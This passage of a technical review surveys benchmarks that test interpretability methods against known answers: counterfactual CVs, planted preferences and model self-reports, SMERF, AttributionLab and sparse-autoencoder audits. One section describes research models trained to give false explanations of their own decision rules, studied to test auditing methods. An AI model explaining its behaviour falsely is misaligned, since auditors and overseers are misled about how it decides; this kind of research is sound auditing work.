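GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then writes a personal statement for each column. It receives the concept values but not the graph. To keep the two statements comparable, it also receives the same *template* and *persona* for both. The template is an outline taken from a real personal statement, and the persona is a few invented facts about the applicant's motives and family. Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Otherwise, random word choices could turn the second statement into a different story.

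The tested model reads both statements. Its change in output is the reference effect:

$$\text{effect} = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x),$$

where $x$ is the original text and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. If the model gave the three quality levels probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the first statement and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the second, the effect would be −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3. As with the birds with removable parts, the reference comes from the model's own responses, so it holds even though the three models that Toker and colleagues trained were right only 49% to 74% of the time.

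### Which explanations came closest

Those three models were DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5. The other two, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, answered from instructions alone.

Most of the eight explanation methods estimate the effect by finding or writing a substitute for the altered text. *Matching* searches a pool of 500 texts for similar ones in which the concept has the new value. *Counterfactual generation* uses another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the original. LEACE instead erases the concept from the model's internal representation, and ConceptShap assigns Shapley values to concepts over a whole dataset.

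Toker and colleagues report an error distance, which averages three measures of the gap between the estimated and the reference effect. They also report *order-faithfulness*, which measures whether the method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on each class.

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
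| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by an untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

ConceptShap does not explain individual texts. When it ranked concepts over a whole dataset, its average order-faithfulness was between 0.33 and 0.45, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 for the best matching method.

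The winning method has an advantage on one of the five tested models, a DeBERTa trained to predict the label, because it measures similarity with a DeBERTa trained for the same task. In the full results, its error was 0.16 on that model but 0.48 on GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on the CV task, counterfactual generation had a lower error than the winning method, at 0.43 against 0.50.

Counterfactual generation's poor overall result reverses an earlier finding on CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, where edits by language models beat matching. CEBaB consists of short restaurant reviews with four concepts, and people wrote the altered versions by editing the originals. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they edit much as people do, by changing as little as possible. In LIBERTy, a change of gender can also alter education and certificates,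 and a language model editing the text has no access to the equations that determine by how much. Matching draws on texts from the same generator, so it can capture these links. The reversal therefore partly reflects which method has access to the generator's data, and the two benchmarks test somewhat different abilities.

Toker and colleagues tried four instructions for the editing model and say they chose the best one, which lists the concepts that may change and those that must stay fixed. In their table, however, another instruction has a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57). The difference is too small to change the ranking.

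### Do proprietary models ignore gender and race?

Toker and colleagues also use these pairs to measure how strongly each model reacts to a concept. For each pair, they add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives 0.6 in the example above, and then average over many pairs. They compare this average with the effect of the same intervention on the true label. They conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their makers trained them to be.

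| Task and concept | Qwen-2.5 (trained on the task) | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV: race | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| CV: gender | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| CV: age | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| CV: education | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 | 1.357 |
| CV: experience | 0.756 | 0.381 | 0.727 | 0.866 |
| Violence: race | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
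| Violence: gender | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Violence: department | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 | 1.232 |

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study, and in the violence task, race affected its predictions more than any other model's, and more than it affected the true label. In the CV task, education had only half its true effect on GPT-4o's predictions, so the reduction isn't limited to demographic concepts. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 never trained on the generated data, so they had no way to learn effects that Toker and colleagues had made up.

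These figures also do not show whether a model discriminates. The intervention changes the applicant's gender in the world, so it can also change their education. The output of a model that ignored gender would still change in response to a better degree. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to change only the stated gender in the input.

### What the writing model changes unasked

The program sets the concept values exactly, but GPT-4o writes the text that expresses them. In one published pair of CVs, the only intended difference is the applicant's socioeconomic status, which rises from low to medium. However, the second applicant's statement also mentions opportunities to lead teams and better client engagement, which are absent from the first. A screening model that favors leadership could therefore rate the second applicant higher even if socioeconomic status had no effect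 on its ratings.

Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the system that generates the data. By that definition, the extra sentences are part of the intervention's effect and the reference is exact, but only for texts generated by GPT-4o. A different language model might add other details, which would change the reference effect even if the tested model stayed the same.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with a similar problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They found that GPT-4o corrects typing errors in nearly every text it rewrites. Suppose a reward model gives two extra points for clean spelling and none for sentiment. If GPT-4o turns a badly typed negative review into a positive one, the score rises by two points, which looks like an effect of sentiment. The researchers therefore have GPT-4o turn the positive version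 back into a negative one and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so their scores are the same.

This correction works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and add to the score. LIBERTy has a comparable safeguard, because GPT-4o writes both texts in a pair. Neither safeguard helps when the unintended change depends on the concept. If GPT-4o regularly credited better-off applicants with leadership, the measured effect of socioeconomic status would include the effect of leadership. One pair isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4o does this. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about rewrites and recommends checking them, for example with human annotators.

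Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample of their texts. The annotators found 94% of the concept values in the text on average, but only 85% in the CVs. They gave the second text 4.4 out of 5 for how convincingly it read as the same person's in a parallel world, with the CVs again rated lowest. Annotators would notice a missing degree more easily than a slightly more confident tone. Another weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the texts and was tested on them, since it may respond differently to its own phrasing than to other people's.

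### Planting the decision rule

In LIBERTy, experimenters know how the texts were generated but not how the tested model reaches its answers. Another approach is to plant a known decision rule in the model itself. Compiled transformers (Tracr) and the small trained transformers in INTERPBENCH have known rules but can't hold a conversation. Fine-tuning can give a full language model a known preference, and that model can then explain in words what it is doing.

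Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each make one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the program drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

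where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to a common range. If Macbeth has a weight of 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height, and the other attributes are equal, a condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 52. It beats one with values of 0.4 and 0.1, which scores 28.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The weights never appeared in the training data. They then took three measurements:

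1. They had the model make 50 new choices for each character, and estimated from these the weights it was really using.
2. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. It couldn't look back at its choices.
3. They put the same question to the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences.

The third measurement controls for common sense. Because the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to want a small condo as a big one, even though anyone might guess that he would prefer the bigger one.

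| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and reports after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found in people. The models' reports clearly reflected some of their new preferences, but with a correlation of 0.54, they accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights before this extra training and 55% after it. Part of the error may come from the reference weights, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

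The training in reporting also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for planted weights, because the models presumably used common sense to decide which cereal a character such as Jean Valjean would prefer, and could have used the same common sense to describe his preferences.

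A planted rule is a valid reference only if the model follows it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test with the rule in the prompt. The smallest of five models followed it in 33.7% of cases and the largest in 96.5%. Plunkett and colleagues avoid this problem by separately measuring the weights the model used and scoring the reports against them.

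### Whether the report depends on the preference

A model can report a preference accurately even if the preference didn't cause the report. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might teach a model to choose large condos and, separately, to say that Macbeth likes large condos. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use the term *causal bypassing* for cases where an intervention makes the report accurate without making it depend on the internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that the model may be recalling stored knowledge about itself instead of observing its decision as it happens. If later training changed the choices, a separately stored description might not change with them, and the report would then be inaccurate.

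One of the same researchers has since looked for the connection inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with openly available Qwen3 models of five sizes. All of them learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the planted weights and the weights they used. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately, and it learned to choose and to report at different times.

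| Stage of training (32 billion parameters) | Planted weights and weights used | Weights used and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues had never trained the model to report. They used both checkpoints to build 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. They used a version of integrated gradients to score how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores (1 would mean the same pattern) averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the original behaviour.

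This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices tend to share a mechanism. It can't be used to certify an individual model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Among 100 characters within a single model, similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.20). The late arrival of accurate reports may also be specific to Qwen3, since Gemma-4 models did not show it.

To train models to explain behaviour that nobody planted, researchers need another source of correct answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of existing interpretability methods. Any systematic errors in those methods then enter the training data, and also the test if the same methods supply its reference answers.

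### Models trained to give false explanations

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained with both a planted rule and, in some cases, a planted explanation of it, which may be false. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2, to make yes/no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy follows a random decision tree over one to four of these fields, and the researchers kept only copies more than 95% accurate. A third of the copies learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to describe a rule based on entirely different fields, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

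GPT-5.1, a stronger language model, then received ten of a copy's decisions and the output of one explanation method, and tried to state the rule. Another model applied that rule to 90 new cases, and the table gives the percentage in which it correctly predicted the copy's decision. RelP is a refinement of gradient attribution.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
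|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| None, but a program that knows the rule is a tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The copy's own explanation was the most useful information when it was true, but a false explanation was worse than none. Gradients and RelP helped in all three groups because they don't rely on the copy's explanation. Several other methods that read the model's internal states, including one based on sparse autoencoders, were not reliably more useful than the ten decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods mostly reflected which fields were present in the input, whether or not the decision depended on them.

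The gains from examining the model's internals are modest compared with the result in the last row. The program in that row did about as well as the gradient without using the internals, because it was designed to look for the right kind of rule. Prediction accuracy understates how much RelP helps, though, since GPT-5.1 also had to work out the exact thresholds from ten examples. On the easier task of identifying which fields the rule uses, RelP raised the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4% in the group without explanation training.

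False explanations lower performance by only about two percentage points, probably because GPT-5.1 could check them against ten real decisions. An auditor without such decisions could not make this check. The copies may produce even the true explanations without using the rule, because they learned to recite them the same way other copies learned to recite false ones.

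## Whether the scores hold in realistic settings

Most of the tests described so far use small models and simple inputs, but people want explanations of medical scans, loan decisions and large language models. *Transfer* is the degree to which results from a generated test hold for realistic models and data. The results that could transfer are a method's absolute score, the ranking of methods, and the conditions under which a method fails.

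Scores, rankings and kinds of failure can each transfer to realistic settings without the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three methods score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on generated pictures and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on photographs. The ranking is the same in both settings, so the test is a good guide for choosing a method. But someone who relied on the best method's explanations because it scored 0.9 on generated pictures would trust them far too much. If all three methods do worst on pictures with several objects, both generated and photographed, the kind of failure has also transferred, and a user would know which explanations to doubt.

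The answer also depends on the model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) raises this problem for research on the insides of language models, where a finding often comes from a single model with its own architecture, starting weights and training data. Trott studied attention heads (parts of an attention layer) that draw mainly on the preceding word or word fragment, using four sizes of the Pythia language model with nine random seeds for each. These heads emerged at about the same point in training across seeds and sizes, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied much more. Their timing in a new Pythia model would therefore be easier to predict than their position.

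### Letters and boxes on photographs

In SMERF, Kim and colleagues directly tested whether the scores hold in realistic settings by replacing the black background of their pictures with photographs of baseball stadiums. They kept the same letters, boxes and rules. For each method, they looked at the group of pictures in which the relevant objects received the smallest share of the attribution.

These worst-case scores again dropped from the simple rules to the complex ones, so this kind of failure carried over, but the absolute scores did not. With the stadium backgrounds, every method scored far below the halfway mark even under the simple rules, which was not the case with the black background. Random noise in the background also lowered the scores. The stadium comparison uses each method's worst group, so it doesn't show how far the average scores fell or whether the methods kept their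 order.

Part of the drop probably comes from the large number of pixels outside the box. The large box covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels. If each of the other 3,996 pixels receives 2.5% as much attribution as a pixel in the box, together they receive as much as the whole box, and its share falls to a half. For the small box, which covers 16 pixels, 0.4% is enough. Some methods avoid this problem on a black background. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives black pixels, whose value is zero, a score of exactly zero, and so does integrated gradients with a black baseline. These methods lose that advantage on a photograph.

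A trained network might also respond to edges in the stadium that resemble a box, so some of the attribution on the background could be correct.

The stadium pictures are still very different from ordinary photographs, since the objects are the same white shapes and the experimenters chose the rules. Kim and colleagues also mention two earlier benchmarks that combine an object from one image with the background of another. They report that these benchmarks, which cover only simple rules, give roughly the same results as their own for such rules. This is modest evidence that SMERF's findings don't depend entirely on its white shapes.

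### Whether a generated score is an upper bound

Kim and colleagues infer that a method's score on SMERF is a rough, optimistic upper bound on its performance in complicated real settings. This would follow if realism only made the task harder. Much of the evidence supports that assumption, since methods also did worse when inputs contained more objects, smoother noise or more strongly correlated columns.

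But a generated world can also make a method perform worse than it would in a realistic one. In AttributionLab, integrated gradients failed with a black baseline because Zhang and colleagues had programmed their hand-set network to react erratically to black. A network that had seen plenty of black during training might handle it much better, so integrated gradients may score higher elsewhere. When features cancelled each other, integrated gradients also did worse on the hand-set networks of Lee and colleagues than on trained networks.

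A low score on a generated task is hard to interpret without knowing why the method failed. A failure that occurs because several objects compete for attention will probably also occur in photographs, but if the cause is peculiar to the generator, the score may understate how well the method works on them.

Zhang and colleagues make a more limited claim. They call a method faithful for a class of networks $\mathcal{F}$ if

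$$M(A, f) \geq \gamma \quad \text{for every network } f \text{ in } \mathcal{F},$$

where $M(A,f)$ is the score of method $A$ on network $f$ and $\gamma$ is the pass mark. This is a precise form of the argument that one failure refutes a general claim while a pass proves little. It holds only if the artificial network belongs to the class.

The definition is also strict, so a method that passes on 999 of 1,000 networks fails it, as does one that passes on none. A user would want to know how often a method fails on the kind of network they have, and a test on a single hand-set network can't measure that.

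Zhang and colleagues also looked for the same failures in VGG16, an ordinary image network trained on photographs. They found three similar patterns:

- DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour on the same object, much as it had confused positive and negative contributions in the generated pictures.
- Integrated gradients highlighted different objects in the same photograph depending on the baseline.
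- LIME's maps were less noisy with regions from SAM, which had also given the best results in the generated task. A vision transformer showed the same improvement.

These comparisons rely on visual inspection of examples. The pattern for integrated gradients is the most convincing, because anyone can see that two baselines give conflicting maps without knowing which map is right. The LIME pattern is the least convincing, because the main evidence for it is that the new maps match human perception better.

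### Using known answers to check the metrics

Researchers can also use generated tasks to check deletion and similar metrics, which apply to any model because they don't need a known answer. If a metric agrees with the truth on generated tasks, it may deserve some trust on real ones. Domeniconi and colleagues took this approach with their metric for class activation maps.

An earlier paper, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022), proposed two metrics for explanations of graph neural networks. One measures whether the network makes the same prediction from the explanation alone, and the other whether its prediction changes when the explanation is removed. The paper reports that these metrics correlate with accuracy where the correct explanation is available, and uses them to compare methods on real datasets. However, the paper's own explanation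 method searches for parts of the graph that meet the same two conditions, which gives it an advantage under these metrics even if they agree well with the truth.

In real data, a network may not use the known cause of an outcome to predict it. For example, chemists know that a structure called nitrobenzene can make a molecule cause mutations, and Tan and colleagues treat it as the correct explanation for a network's prediction. But the network may have learned to recognise such molecules by another feature.

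Zhang and colleagues used AttributionLab to check the metrics Insertion, Deletion and *Sensitivity-N*. Sensitivity-N repeatedly blacks out $N$ random pixels and measures how well the sum of their attributions tracks the network's output. The team ranked eight attribution methods by true F1 score and by each metric, then calculated the rank correlation between each metric's ranking and the F1 ranking. They did this for a network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours and for one that does not.

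The published correlations don't match the rankings in the paper's appendix, so the table gives both the published values and those calculated from the rankings.

| Metric | Unpredictable network, published | Predictable network, published | Unpredictable network, from the rankings | Predictable network, from the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
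| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

In both versions, all three metrics agree less with the truth when the network reacts unpredictably. That case is closer to ordinary trained networks.

The exact numbers are weak evidence. To be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 with ten methods and about 0.74 with eight. Only one figure in each version passes the relevant threshold. Zhang and colleagues also used a different reference for each network. For the unpredictable network they counted only the pixels that support the prediction, while for the other they counted all relevant pixels. The appendix also describes the supposedly predictable network as still susceptible to unfamiliar colours.

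In a simpler task with white pixels on black, the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00. This isn't strong support for the metrics, because Zhang and colleagues had to adapt them to the task. The adapted versions of Insertion and Deletion in effect count how many of the highest-scoring pixels are white, and the white pixels are also the reference.

A metric that agrees with the truth on generated pictures might still disagree with it on photographs, for instance because the network reacts differently to missing pixels.

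### Generated features for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have explored this indirect route further for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. At each step, a language model holds its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Because of superposition, a single number in the list usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

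$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j + b.$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $z_j$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero for any given activation. Each direction and its strength form a *latent*. Researchers hope that each latent matches a feature the language model uses, such as legal terminology, but training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active latents. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't directly check whether the autoencoder has found them.

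In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from features they chose. The standard version has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each activation, the program switches on an average of about 34 features, draws a strength for each and adds up the scaled directions. Some features are much more common than others. About two thirds of all features belong to trees, where "golden retriever", for example, can be active only if "dog" is active, and "dog" only if "animal" is.

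Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of feature directions, which is true by construction in this test. An autoencoder that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model. Kim and colleagues speak of an upper bound, but their reasoning is the same in that both expect a method to do no better in reality than in the test.

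They also argue that the results transfer, because five patterns that researchers had already seen with real language models appear in the generated data:

- Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general features before specific ones, do well at representing features but poorly at reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one after another, do the opposite.
- Autoencoders are worse than simple classifiers at detecting concepts.
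- The number of active latents controls a trade-off between precision and recall.
- Two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform almost equally well.

This is better evidence than most benchmarks offer, because it compares generated and real results for both rankings and kinds of failure. But the designers knew these patterns when they built the generator, and a list of five matches doesn't show how many patterns failed to match. The generator also includes trees of features, which suit the Matryoshka design. Some of the results from real language models also rely on metrics that may be unreliable.

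The ranking changed with a different generator. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with no trees and no correlations between them. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

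In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka was clearly better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU at finding features, but it had no such advantage here. The trees may explain the difference. The number of latents also differed, since Korznikov and colleagues allowed one per true feature and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed one for every four. If a ranking can change between two generated worlds, it is risky to assume it will hold for a language model.

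### Partly random autoencoders on real models

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the metrics on two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, whose true features are unknown. They trained autoencoders in which part of the network was random. In one version, the directions kept their random starting values. In another, the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, was random. In a third, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction (1 means identical). If a metric measures whether an autoencoder has found the true features, these versions should score much lower on it than fully trained ones.

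| Metric | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

To measure interpretability, one language model describes each latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent is active. Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from only a few latents. Causal editing tests whether changing the latents alters one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without altering other facts about it.

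The gaps are small, and the partly random version scored slightly higher on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

"Random" is a little misleading for the third version, though. If a direction starts at right angles to a true feature, training can still raise their similarity to 0.6 without breaking the 0.8 limit, so the autoencoder can learn a good deal about the features. It still shouldn't score nearly as well as one that matches them closely, so the result suggests that the metrics are insensitive to how well the directions match.

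This design avoids the problem of transfer by putting a known fault into an autoencoder for a real language model. It can show that a metric misses the fault, but not that the metric ranks two ordinary autoencoders correctly, because that requires a known answer for both.

### An audit with 35 autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) used SynthSAEBench to audit metrics from SAEBench, the standard collection for sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the generated activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and measured each one's true quality as the average similarity between its directions and the matching true features.

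The audit covered three types of metric on these autoencoders. Besides sparse probing, there were two that switch latents off:

- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for detecting one class, such as a profession. It measures whether this harms the detection of that class more than the detection of others.

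This test could not include two other metrics, for interpretability and causal editing. The interpretability metric needs text to describe, and the causal editing metric needs a language model whose answers can change, but the generated features are only random directions with no connection to text or a language model. A generated test may therefore be unable to check the metrics closest to what users care about.

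The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and true quality. The user chooses the number of latents, which is how many the classifier can use in sparse probing and how many are switched off in the other two metrics. The row for sparse probing uses combinations of features that the autoencoders were expected to learn.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
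| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 35 autoencoders, a correlation above about 0.33 would normally be distinguishable from zero, although seven versions of the same design are not fully independent. Sparse probing did best overall, but it can barely distinguish good autoencoders from excellent ones. With 16 latents and single features, almost all the autoencoders scored above 0.99, while their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

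SCR also failed a simpler check. Chanin included a perfect autoencoder, built directly from the true features. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

Chanin also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and applied the metrics throughout training. With 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. SCR showed the same kind of failure in the generated data, where the correlation was negative.

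The results for TPP match less well. In the generated data, TPP correlated best with true quality (0.60) when it used 500 latents, but this setting worked poorly on the real model, so the generated data would have been a bad guide to choosing it. Chanin also used a second measure of true quality, which tests whether each latent is active at the right times. On that measure, TPP's correlation with 500 latents was −0.49. Whether the generated data and the real model agree therefore depends on which measure of quality is used.

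The details of the generated world also matter. When Chanin varied them within reasonable limits, SCR's correlation with true quality at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a researcher who tried only the most favourable world would have concluded that SCR was excellent. Some of this range is probably noise, because Chanin ran each variation with a single random seed and SCR used only about a dozen pairs of features.

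### How stable rankings are on real data

If the ranking of methods changes from one real dataset to the next, generated tasks can hardly predict it. Two large studies of attribution methods differ in their results on how much the ranking changes.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight methods by removing pixels, starting with either the most or the least important. They checked how well the rankings agreed across three datasets (aerial images, food and general photographs) and three networks. Rank correlations were strong, which they defined as above 0.8, in 5 of 18 comparisons when only the dataset changed and in 2 of 18 when only the network changed. For example, guided backpropagation was among the best methods for one network on general photographs but third from last for the same type of network on food.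 ROAD, the metric that did well in the tests by Domeniconi and colleagues, gave no strong correlations among the four combinations that Duan and colleagues tried.

The cut-off of 0.8 is demanding, so many of the rankings that missed it may still have been fairly similar. But measurement noise is unlikely to explain all the changes, because the rankings hardly changed when Duan and colleagues compared different stages of the same training run. The particular dataset and network seem to affect the order, perhaps partly through how the network reacts to missing pixels.

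Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found more stable rankings. They evaluated 17 methods with 20 metrics on ordinary images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that outline an object), using three datasets and three types of network for each. Most rankings changed little between datasets or networks within one type of data. The main exceptions were class activation maps and LRP, which depended on the type of network. The rankings changed a lot between types of data. LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16th out of 17 on images but 6th out of 14 on point clouds, which have far fewer dimensions.

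The studies differ partly because Klein and colleagues combined many metrics and took medians, which reduces the influence of any one combination's quirks, while Duan and colleagues compared the combinations one at a time. Klein and colleagues' metrics often disagreed. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and Occlusion, the metrics agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases.

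Neither study had a known answer, so a stable ranking could reflect a bias that the metrics share. In the overall ranking by Duan and colleagues, the top three methods were input × gradient (each pixel's value times its gradient), integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and deconvolution came last. This roughly matches SMERF, where the same three were among the stronger methods and deconvolution was among the weakest. The two rankings could agree because of a shared bias, rather than because the ranking transfers. SMERF's black background favours methods that multiply by the pixel's value. A deletion test that sets pixels to zero also favours them, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. The rankings also differ on LRP, which was one of the best methods in SMERF but fifth of eight in Duan and colleagues' ranking.

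### How to measure transfer

A proper study of transfer would need realistic tasks with known answers, which are difficult to create. An experimenter could start with a generated task and make it more realistic one step at a time, replacing first the background, then the objects, then the network, while keeping the rule the same. If the scores drop at one step, the change made at that step is the likely cause.

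The last step could use real images with a planted cause. For example, an experimenter could add a small mark to some chest X-rays and change the labels so that only the mark predicts them. After training a network on these images, the experimenter could add and remove the mark to check whether the network relies on it. Everything in this task except the labeling rule would be realistic. A second version could make the label depend on both the mark and a real medical sign, since explanation methods tend to do worse when several features matter.

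The study would then run the same methods on all the tasks, with the same settings and scoring rule. It should include an edge detector and random scores as baselines, because the chance-level score can change when the pictures do. The researchers should also record their predictions before seeing the realistic results. Otherwise they could easily notice the patterns that match and overlook the rest, which is a weakness of the five patterns in SynthSAEBench.

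Each kind of transfer needs its own measure. For absolute scores, the measure is the average gap between a method's scores in generated environments and its scores in realistic settings. Researchers could correct for even a large gap if it were similar across methods, but if it varied widely, a method's score in generated environments would be a poor predictor of its score in realistic settings.

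Rank correlation is the natural measure for comparing rankings, but a study with few methods can't estimate it well. With ten methods, a correlation of 0.65 is barely significant and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. With 20 methods, a correlation of about 0.45 is enough for significance. Several versions of the same method would add less information than the same number of unrelated methods.

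The correlation between rankings on generated and real tasks also needs to be compared with the correlation between rankings on two real datasets. If two real datasets typically have a correlation of 0.5, a generated task that has the same correlation with a real one would be as good a guide as another real dataset. It would be a much worse guide if real datasets typically had a correlation of 0.9 with each other.

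To check whether the generated tests predict kinds of failure, the study should compare groups of inputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tests predict that a method will fail in 20 groups of realistic pictures and succeed in another 20. If the method fails in 15 of the first 20 and 12 of the second, the failure rates are 75% and 60%. The tests have then hardly helped to tell safe cases from unsafe ones, even though the prediction looks good on the first 20 groups alone.

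The experiments above supply parts of such a study. The stadium pictures change one aspect of a generated task while keeping its rules, and Chanin's audit applies the same metrics to generated activations and a real language model. The early steps need little computing power, since Kim and colleagues could run all of SMERF on a computer with one graphics card and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Realistic networks need more. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a much more powerful graphics card for each autoencoder, and a study of transfer would require training many models to separate the effect of realism from random variation between training runs.
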